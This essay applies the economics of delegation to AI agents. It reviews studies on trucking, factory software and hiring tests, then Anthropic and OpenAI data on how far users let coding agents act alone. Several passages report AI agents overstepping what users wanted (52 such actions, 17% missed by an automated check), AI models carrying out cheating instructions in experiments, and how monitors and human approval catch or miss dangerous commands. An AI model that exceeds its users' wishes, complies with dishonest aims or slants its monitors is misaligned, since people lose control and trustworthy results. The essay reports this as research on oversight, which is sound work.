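A manufacturer can send goods in its own trucks or hire a trucking company. Drivers in a manufacturer's own fleet are more likely to unload and sort the goods as well as drive. The extra work makes them harder to supervise, because a driver can unload slowly and then speed to the next stop. It also makes the truck harder to schedule. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard 2003), fleet managers said they could predict the length of a simple delivery to within half an hour, but the window was two or three hours if the driver also had to handle the cargo.

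Trip recorders showed how long drivers spent at each stop, so they should have made the mixed job easier to supervise and led manufacturers to use their own fleets more. Tracking systems offered the same benefit but also helped trucking companies find return loads, which should have shifted work to those companies. The table shows the share of trucks in companies' own fleets. The groups are not the same in the two periods.

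| Groups of trucks with | 1987 to 1992 | 1992 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Few new computers | 54% to 54% | 57% to 55% |
| Many new trip recorders | 50% to 54% | 50% to 54% |
| Many new tracking systems | 33% to 32% | 42% to 39% |

Baker and Hubbard found that, after allowing for other changes, a group where trip recorders spread to an extra 20 percent of trucks moved about 2 percentage points further toward companies' own fleets. Replacing those recorders with tracking systems was associated with a 3-point shift away from company fleets.

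The most convincing detail is that trip recorders made a difference for packaged food and mixed cargo, which a driver can carry into a shop, but not for goods such as lumber and machinery. If companies had simply come to prefer running their own trucks, the recorders should have gone with the same shift for lumber. Still, the surveys didn't ask what drivers did besides driving, so Baker and Hubbard could only infer that drivers' jobs became more varied. They also tried to isolate the effect of the computers using outside influences on who bought them, such as region and how often trucks crossed state lines. The results pointed the same way but were too noisy to separate the effects of the two devices with any confidence.

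If the inference is right, the same recorder led some drivers to lose the right to refuse a load and others to gain a wider range of tasks. Both could happen to a single AI agent. Because of its logs, a shop might let it handle suppliers as well as refunds, and the manager might also have reason to set stricter rules for how it does either.

The changes took time. Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, estimated that by 1997 the more advanced computers let trucks that had them do 13 percent more useful work, a larger gain than in 1992. The shift in who did the hauling was also clearer after 1992 than before. Companies that have used AI agents for only a year or two may likewise not have reorganized around them yet.

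### Helping the person below or the person above

Garicano's hierarchy model predicts that decisions move down when answers become easier to look up, and up when it becomes easier to ask someone higher up. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the first effect with nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor. Its example of the second is ambassadors, who once decided on war and peace because asking home took too long, and now mostly deliver messages.

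They tested the idea on about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. They measured discretion using the 2006 interviews with plant managers, and got records of each manufacturer's software from a company that sells marketing data to computer firms.

Three kinds of technology mattered. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software records orders, stocks, machine failures and finances in one system, so a plant manager can look them up. Computer-aided design and manufacturing tools help production workers solve problems themselves. Intranets, which link a company's sites, make it easier to ask headquarters questions.

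Plant managers scored 0.19 of a standard deviation higher on discretion in firms with ERP than in similar firms without it, and 0.19 lower in firms with intranets. In a firm that installed both, computers would therefore appear to have made no difference. The number of computers per employee, which many earlier studies relied on, had no clear relationship with discretion. Where workers had design and manufacturing tools, they had more say over their tasks and pace, and plant managers had more people reporting directly to them. Intranets seemed to reduce workers' say too, but that estimate could easily be due to chance.

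These are modest correlations, and cause could run the other way, since a firm that already trusts its plant managers has more reason to buy them good software. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for outside influences on whether firms bought each technology. For ERP they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the largest supplier, SAP, has its headquarters, because nearby firms were more likely to have it. For intranets they used differences between countries in the price of data lines. The signs stayed the same, but in one version ERP raised discretion by 1.7 standard deviations and intranets lowered it by 3. The directions of these effects deserve more confidence than their sizes, which are about 9 and 16 times as large as the simple correlations and hard to believe. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that the outside influences predict adoption less well than they would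 like.

It is also unclear why ERP is associated with more discretion for plant managers. Headquarters may leave a manager alone because ERP lets him look things up, or because it lets headquarters see his results. Bloom and colleagues found that differences in bonuses didn't explain the pattern, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a boss can judge a manager by his results without paying him a bonus.

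### Managers who overruled a test

Unlike the trucking and factory technologies, which helped people make or check decisions, a job test produces its own rating of each applicant. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that began using an online test to hire for low-skilled service jobs. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, the test put each applicant in a top, middle or bottom group. The firms encouraged managers to use the result but left the choice to them.

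The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, as an earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* explains, so the researchers could compare places that had it with places that didn't yet. With the test, new employees stayed about 15 percent longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often overruled the test by passing over applicants with better scores made worse hires on average. If these managers had noticed something the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer than those of managers who followed it. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

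The first result is stronger because it relies on differences in when locations got the test. Managers weren't randomly assigned to overrule the test more often, and those who did may also have been worse at training or keeping staff. How long an employee stays is also only one part of being a good hire, though it matters a lot in jobs with high turnover.

The finding is about averages, so it doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake. But it suggests that people who have the right to overrule a system use it too often, and this does more damage as the system gets better. Suppose an AI agent decides refunds, and the manager reverses 60 percent of its wrong decisions but also 5 percent of its right ones.

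| AI agent's errors | Errors after she overrules |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 6.75% |
| 1% | 5.35% |

She makes the refunds more accurate only if the agent is wrong more than about 8 percent of the time. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, she makes them less accurate, although she still catches most of its mistakes. She could keep the right to overrule the agent but use it only when she is very sure. She might then reverse 30 percent of its wrong decisions and 1 percent of its right ones, which would lower the error rate from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent.

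A shop could record each reversal and have someone else check later who was right. This is easier for refunds than for hiring, because an employer never finds out how long a rejected applicant would have stayed.

This evidence is not a good argument against letting people stop an AI agent in an emergency. The hiring managers made the same kind of decision repeatedly, and the test drew on experience with similar applicants. When a batch of kettles turns out to be a fire risk, the agent may have no relevant experience. Even if letting staff overrule the agent makes ordinary refund decisions slightly less accurate, the benefit in one such emergency could outweigh that loss. The shop might therefore limit reversals of routine decisions but let anyone on the staff halt the agent.

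### What AI monitoring tools resemble

In trucking and manufacturing, a technology's effect depended on whether it informed superiors, informed subordinates, or made work easier to verify. Tools for managing AI agents can be sorted the same way, although the last column of this table is a prediction rather than a finding.

| Tool for AI agents | Closest earlier technology | Likely effect on the agent's discretion |
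|---|---|---|
| Log of its actions that somebody reads later | Trip recorder | More kinds of task, stricter rules about how |
| Live view, with a way to redirect it | Tracking system | Less, unless the work is routine |
| Access to the company's records | ERP software | More |
| Approval requests sent to a manager's phone | Intranet | Less |
| Recommendations with a measured track record | Job test | More, if people overrule it less |

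A company may well buy several of these tools in one package. Their effects could then cancel out, as those of ERP and intranets nearly did, even though the tools matter. For example, if a shop's software offers both full logs and one-tap approval, the agent's discretion will depend on which one the manager habitually uses.

Approval requests may be the feature to watch. They look like a safety measure with almost no downside, so a manager could easily set the agent to ask about everything. She would then have the reverse of the ambassador's problem, with a capable agent that decides very little and more questions than she has time to read properly.

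The historical cases may not carry over completely. Baker and Hubbard note that the telegraph helped create large, integrated companies in the nineteenth century, while better communication in trucking favored smaller ones. They leave open whether their results hold in other industries. Also, trip recorders probably saved fuel in large part because drivers knew that somebody would look at the disk. If checks don't deter an AI agent, its log is useful only for finding and fixing faults, as the recorders' engine data was for mechanics.

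## Do people keep or hand over decisions for reasons the models leave out?

Most of the models so far assume that a manager cares only about what a decision earns her. Real managers may also enjoy being in charge, or be glad to let someone else refuse an angry customer. Company records seldom show which motive mattered, so economists have looked for both motives in laboratory games, where they can calculate what each choice should earn.

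### Paying to stay in charge

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. Of 35 cards lying face down, one is best for the principal and another is best for the subordinate, each worth 40 points to that player. The other 33 are worth nothing. One more card lies face up and is worth 10 points to both players. The principal first decides whether to keep the right to choose a card or give it to the subordinate for that round. Each player then picks a probability *e* of learning where all the cards are and gives up 25*e*² points for it. Finally, the player without the right recommends a card, and the other player chooses one.

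Across all versions of the game, 504 people took part, mostly students in Zurich. They played for real money and typically earned about $35 for an hour. The subordinate's best card was worth 20 points to the principal in some sessions and 35 in others. Given the 10 points she could always have, those values mean a congruence of 0.33 or 0.83. With these costs, she should keep the right to decide in the first case and give it away in the second.

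| His best card is worth to her | Her best card is worth to him | Should delegate | Did delegate | Her average if she kept the right | Her average if she delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Never | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Never | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Always | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Always | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

When principals should have given away the right to decide, they kept it well over half the time, although those who delegated earned 30 to 45 percent more. Better players may have delegated more often, which would explain some of that gap. But Fehr and colleagues also asked the principals how hard they expected their subordinates to search. Judging by their answers, delegating would have paid better in 68 percent of the third-row cases where they kept the right, and in 92 percent of the fourth-row ones. Practice helped only a little. In a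 version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, principals delegated only 57 percent of the time in the second half.

Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. A principal who has given up the right to decide may find her own best card, only for the subordinate to choose his. She earns the same as if she had found nothing, yet principals were less likely to delegate again after this happened. In another version, the player without the right to decide couldn't search, so nobody could be overruled. Principals then delegated 67 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent in a similar game with overruling, even though they gained less from delegating. Fehr and colleagues think the cause is regret, because an overruled principal knows she could have had her favorite.

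Subordinates' effort also differed from the theory, though on average they searched about as hard as they should have, given what they expected the other player to do. Subordinates who had never held the right to decide did not search at all in 29 to 50 percent of cases, even though they would have given up only 0.06 points for a 5 percent chance of finding the answer. Players who held the right searched harder than was worthwhile.

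Employees who work under an AI with the final say might give up in the same way, but an AI agent presumably wouldn't. The agent can't overrule a manager who keeps the right to overrule it. The regret that Fehr and colleagues describe therefore gives her a reason to keep formal authority, but it shouldn't stop her from approving whatever the agent proposes.

### What is a decision worth in itself?

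A principal might also keep control because she dislikes risk. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated this motive from valuing control for its own sake. Each principal first stated how much effort a subordinate would have to make before she would let him decide. His effort set the chance of success, so her answer identified two gambles she found equally attractive, one in which she decided and one in which he did. She later priced the same two gambles with no decision attached to either. If she had cared only about the money and the risk, she would have priced them equally.

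Suppose a manager has a 60 percent chance of winning $100 if she decides, and will hand the decision to an assistant only if the assistant's chance is at least 70 percent. Later she values the same gambles, with no decision attached, at $60 and $70. She was therefore giving up $10, or about 17 percent of $60, to keep the decision. The average in the experiment was also about 17 percent.

A preference of this size would delay delegation to AI agents but not prevent it. If an agent already does as well as the manager and its results improve by 10 percent a year, she will hand over the decision about a year and a half later than if she cared only about results.

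### Letting someone else be unfair

Other motives make people delegate too much. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had principals either decide repeatedly how much money to share with another person or hire someone to decide for them. Recipients got much less when principals hired someone, and often almost nothing. Principals tended to hire the people who shared least, so they could be selfish without choosing a selfish amount themselves.

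Delegating can also protect a person from other people's anger. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let one person in a group of four choose how to divide 20 points or delegate the choice to a second person. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair split gave those two 9 each and the other two 1 each. One of the other two could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the rest of the group.

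| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, in a separate version | 2.98 | 0.68 |

When nobody could punish, 17 percent of deciders delegated, compared with 56 percent when punishment was possible. With punishment possible, deciders earned an average of 5.93 points by delegating, 4.80 by choosing the fair split and 4.73 by choosing the unfair one. The whole advantage of delegating came from shifting the blame, since delegating would have earned deciders only about 4.75 points if they had lost as many points for the delegate's unfair choice as for their own.

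But the option to delegate didn't make outcomes less fair. When punishment was possible, groups ended up with the unfair split 39 percent of the time if the decider could delegate and 38 percent if he couldn't, because most delegates chose the fair split. These deciders had to take whichever delegate they got, whereas Hamman's principals could look for someone selfish. A company that chooses among AI vendors and writes the instructions is more like Hamman's principals.

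Deciders could also shift some blame to a die, but less than to a human delegate. In that version, they lost 4.64 points if they chose the unfair split themselves. Using the die spared them about a third of the punishment, compared with more than two thirds for a human delegate. It isn't clear whether an AI agent is more like the die or the delegate. It weighs the case as a person would, but customers can't make it suffer for a decision they resent. They might blame the vendor, or the manager for leaving the decision to a machine. If the manager does escape some of the blame, she has a reason to hand over her most unpopular decisions first, whether or not the agent is good at them.

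### Asking an AI to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people also leave dishonesty to machines. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could cheat by reporting sixes. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it and instructed it in one of three ways.

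| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a person has to state that a die roll of two should be reported as a six, whereas someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave that step to the program. The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the difference, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and someone who picked a setting at random would have been classed as a cheat six times out of seven. Still, the results were much the same when the researchers relabeled the dial, and in a second experiment where participants could choose whether to delegate.

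A manager could do the same thing at the refund desk without quite meaning to. She might never tell her AI agent to refuse valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain, but if she tells it to keep refund costs as low as possible, it may refuse those claims anyway.

Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for human and AI delegates. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. People didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to, although they asked for slightly more in a second task on declaring income for tax. Human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 95 percent in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task, where the tax went to the Red Cross. The best remedy was to add an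 explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions.

The stakes were tiny, since nobody could earn more than 60 cents from the die. The models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested five newer AI systems on a related problem, choosing a worker's hours. All five picked the option with the best score when that was their only aim. When the instructions added a conflicting aim, Claude mostly kept to that option, while versions of GLM, GPT and Qwen often moved away from it. How readily an AI agent goes along with a questionable aim may therefore depend heavily on the vendor.

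Delegating to a machine doesn't always make people behave worse. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), people in one experiment bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed than in person. Having to choose a rule before knowing what the other side will do may help. But setting rules in advance doesn't always improve behavior, since people who wrote rules for reporting die rolls in Köbis's experiment were less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves.

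Customers may also behave worse with an AI agent. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a finding by Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine instead of a person. If 2 percent of the shop's 1,000 monthly refund claims are false now, and that rises to 6 percent with an AI agent, the 40 extra false claims at $50 each would cost up to $2,000 a month. Unlike a mere preference for staying in charge, this risk is a sound reason to delegate less.

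### Too little trust and too much

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using a system after seeing it make small mistakes. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found people are more willing to use a system if they can step in. In the paper's own experiment, 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested offers, one with a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and one with a delegate that could make the offers itself. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which traded better than people did.

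Participants preferred the AI adviser (44 percent) to the AI delegate (19 percent), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gain. The AI's offers were better than people's in all three games, but people using the adviser or the coach often changed or ignored its suggestions.

This looks like the reluctance that Fehr and colleagues found, but it was less clearly a mistake because much of the benefit went to other players. When someone used the delegate, group members who didn't use it gained 21.6 percent more. The evidence that users themselves gained was only suggestive, so a selfish player had less reason to prefer the delegate than the group's results imply.

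Surveys also suggest that people want to keep some control. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often wanted AI to do large parts of a task while a person stayed involved or had the final say. In Köbis's later studies, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. But they gave up nothing by saying so, and some might change their minds if doing the task themselves took all afternoon.

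People can also trust an AI too much. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people were much more likely to hand over a task if they believed the AI would get it right. Knowing more about AI made no reliable difference. Aversion and over-reliance can therefore both come from a wrong belief about the system's accuracy. A manager who gets ten angry calls about an agent's refunds may trust it too little, even if it makes fewer mistakes than her assistant did. She may trust the same agent too much with suppliers, where a bad choice can take a year to show.

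Few of these experiments show what people do when a lot of money depends on a current model. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) used real bonuses that could depend on the lotteries an AI agent picked for its 296 participants. But it mainly studied what information people give an agent, and the bonuses were much smaller than a year's purchasing budget.

### From the laboratory to the firm

A preference for keeping control can cost far more in a firm than it did in the Zurich laboratory, because the students paid for control out of their own earnings, while a hired manager pays for it mostly with the owner's money. Suppose a manager's bonus is 2 percent of the shop's profit, and staying in charge of purchasing is worth $200 a year to her. She will keep the decision unless delegating it would raise the shop's profit by more than $10,000 a year.

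The owner can overrule her, though, and competition can force her to delegate if rival shops do so and undercut her prices. Firms also make many decisions in groups. In later experiments, teams that agreed easily placed little value on the right to decide, while teams that argued valued it very highly.

Avoiding blame is probably a stronger motive in firms than in the laboratory, because a manager can lose her job over a bad decision, while a subject in an experiment loses only a few francs. This motive could lead her to hand over a decision or to keep it. For example, she may leave layoffs to an AI system so that she doesn't have to answer for them, but choose the supplier herself because she expects to be blamed for letting a machine get it wrong.

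The motives that make a manager slower to delegate mainly lead her to keep the right to overrule the agent, while those that make her quicker to delegate affect who actually decides. She can act on both by keeping that right and seldom using it. Competition should gradually weaken her taste for control, which costs the shop money. It won't necessarily weaken the temptation to give an AI agent a vague goal without asking how the agent meets it, since a shop that wrongly refuses refunds can make more money until its customers notice.

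## How much do people now let AI agents decide?

Software developers have used AI agents heavily enough for company logs to record their habits. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI have also published figures on how their own staff use agents. Both companies earn more when customers trust agents with more work, and they choose which figures to release. Outsiders can rarely produce their own figures because the companies hold the logs.

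### Less approval, more interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. At the time, the program asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.)

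This is close to Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, since these users let the agent act first and step in only when they see a need. Suppose an agent takes ten actions in a turn, and a developer needs ten seconds to read each request. Approving them all takes 100 seconds. If she instead lets the agent run and has to undo its work in 9 percent of turns, at five minutes each time, she spends an average of 27 seconds a turn. Approving everything in advance is better only if undoing a mistake takes more than about 18 minutes and she would have noticed the mistake in the request.

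Most of what agents do seems easy enough to undo. Anthropic also looked at about a million actions by agents its customers had built, and only 0.8 percent, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

The comparison between new and experienced users has some weaknesses. People who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits. Some users may also have taken a while to find the setting. Interruptions aren't always corrections, either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct something (32 percent of interruptions), but 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

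Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, most often to offer a choice between approaches. This resembles Garicano's hierarchy, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve to the level above. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so it seems partly able to tell when a task is hard. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may still stop at the wrong moments.

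Among the agents that customers built, a person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex ones. This result fits the theory less well, since one might expect the reverse if people checked most carefully where mistakes do the most harm. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many. Complex tasks also aren't necessarily dangerous, and Anthropic found few groups of actions that combined high risk with high autonomy.

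### Deployment overhang

Anthropic uses "deployment overhang" for the gap between how much autonomy models can handle and how much they exercise in practice. Half of Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Yet the evaluation group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

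Anthropic warns against comparing these numbers directly, because METR's figure is the time a person would need to do the task. An agent might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes, so the size of the overhang is unknown.

The overhang may also reflect sound judgment by users. If a model completes half of all five-hour tasks, and a finished task is worth $200 to a developer while a failed one costs her $250 to clean up, handing over the whole job loses her $25 on average. She would do better to split it into smaller pieces and check each one, which would show up in the logs as short turns.

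The longest turns nearly doubled in length over about three months, growing steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were learning to trust the agent, in addition to the models getting better. That is plausible but hard to prove. In economic models of delegation, each manager has her own threshold for when a subordinate is good enough to delegate to. If thousands of users have different thresholds and try a new model on different days, turn length could rise smoothly even if better models were the only cause.

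People also seem to trust agents more as the agents become more competent. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, and the average number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session.

### Planning and execution

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates who makes the decisions when people work with an agent, which the length of the agent's run doesn't show. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

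A manager divides work in much the same way when she sets a refund policy and leaves individual refunds to her assistant. But every decision counts equally in the percentages. For example, Anthropic classified the choice of programming language as execution, although a company may have to keep using that language for years.

The figures also exclude agents that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Those agents presumably make more of their own decisions, so people probably do less than 70 percent of the planning across all of Claude Code.

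Agents did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the task. An instruction from a user rated as a novice typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. The rating reflects knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules her accounting script must enforce. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, Anthropic found 9 percent more actions for each step up the five-point scale. That compounds to about 41 percent from novice to expert, compared with 140 percent before these adjustments.

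This may not contradict the theory, even though the refund example implies that a manager who can estimate refunds well herself should be less willing to leave them to somebody else. More actions don't necessarily mean more discretion. An expert who spells out every rule may leave the agent little to decide, even if it takes 12 steps to carry out her instruction. She can probably also check the result faster than a novice could, which makes a longer run less risky.

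Sessions with more expert users also went better. Novices achieved a success confirmed in the record, for example by a passed test, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Some of this difference may be circular, because the rating depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A smooth session could have made the user look more expert.

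### Approving 97 percent of requests

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to take a single action but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented.

The difference makes sense if people put their attention where it is worth most. A plan is readable and comes before dozens of actions, so changing it early can save a lot of work. A request to run one command is usually harmless. (Some of the rejected plans may have needed only a small change.)

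The 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people approve commands without thinking, though it looks like what Aghion and Tirole called rubber-stamping. If 97 percent of commands are fine, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of them. To find out whether people notice the bad commands, somebody has to know which ones are bad.

Anthropic did know in the test mentioned earlier, in which people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89 percent. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

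People caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. By the earlier rule, a $2 review would be worth its cost only if the expected loss were at least about $12 early in a session, or about $40 later. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than someone guarding her own customer database. But people who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual. The swapped command was also obviously dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often subtler.

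Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of the check on 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17 percent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't said whether it may overwrite the code's shared history. The instruction is incomplete, like the shop's refund policy before anyone knew about the kettles, and detecting danger better wouldn't settle what the user meant.

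The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to influence the decision. This is a practical way to deal with slanted proposals from a subordinate. The check loses some useful information, but in Anthropic's tests it did worse when it could read the explanations and the results of the agent's actions.

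### Automatic checking becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making automatic checking the default for individual users and small teams. The agent now acts without asking unless the check blocks it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

In August, automatic checking was still optional for large customers on enterprise plans and for companies that reach Claude through cloud providers, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make automatic checking the default in most of its other Claude apps for individuals and teams, and promised to email enterprise administrators before changing their default.

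The old default of requesting permission protected people less than it might seem. By June, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission requests, either altogether or for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with them off. Automatic checking added oversight for users who had turned the requests off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 percent of those with automatic checking. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose between the two methods and may have approved actions by hand when the work was riskier.

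Some of Anthropic's customers give AI agents more freedom on some tasks than on others. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed staff at three companies that Anthropic had picked as examples. One engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses automatic checking for all his coding. His team lets agents work overnight on research where a score shows whether each attempt is an improvement. But when Claude comments on a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each comment before it goes out. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking every action by hand when he works on systems that customers depend on. Anthropic also recommends this for high-stakes changes.

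According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Part of that increase reflects Anthropic's choice of a new default. Many people never change a default, so the figure doesn't show how much discretion they would have granted if asked to choose.

### AI research at the AI companies

Agents may have the most autonomy in AI research, where the companies that build them also use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human help. The figures below, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), group the tasks by how long a person would need to do them.

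| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differed widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The gap exists partly because some tasks are harder for current agents. Ease of checking can't explain all of it, because engineers can test whether such code works and how fast it runs.

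These rates measure competence, and a competent agent may still have little authority. An agent that reliably spots a failing training run might still have to ask before stopping it. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents, so they could fall if researchers assigned harder tasks, even if the agents were improving.

OpenAI's researchers seem to divide decisions with agents much as Claude Code's users do. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports, from data OpenAI released in September, that high-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

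Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring who is in charge. It estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude at least collaborated in over 90 percent of it.

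A rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months may look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below the line between collaborating and leading in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them across it. Claude also did the rating, and its errors could easily be biased in one direction.

Anthropic relies heavily on software to check these agents. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Other software scans the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

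Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures, and METR has already investigated how much AI speeds up research at the company. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in that project. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly AI doubling the pace of progress. This is better evidence than Anthropic's figures alone that the agents do a lot of useful work. But a company could double its pace while people still made all the important decisions.

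### What sets the pace elsewhere?

Software development accounted for nearly half of the million actions that Anthropic examined for its February study. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for at most a few percent. The sample somewhat overstates software's share, because a coding agent may take hundreds of actions on a single task. Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, who found that the agents companies had deployed were mostly simple and that people supervised them.

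Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. This fits the earlier prediction about measurable work, as does the concentration of agent use in software. But software developers also built these tools and tried them first, so other fields may just be a few years behind.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer another explanation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly, which will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The essay announces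 a new research organization and sets out its founders' beliefs, so the explanation is more a hypothesis than a finding.

If they are right, one would expect both the deployment overhang and the slower switch at large companies, which have security teams and administrators to satisfy. Claude's role grew very quickly in Anthropic's own research department, which has fewer such obstacles because its staff know the models well and the company sets its own rules.

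But agents also improved over the same months. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, so better agents could explain much of the growth without any change in how the companies work. Vendors can also affect how much people delegate. When Anthropic changed a default, a great many users began delegating more within weeks, which suggests that one update can sometimes produce a change that customers would have taken years to make themselves.

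### Which predictions fit?

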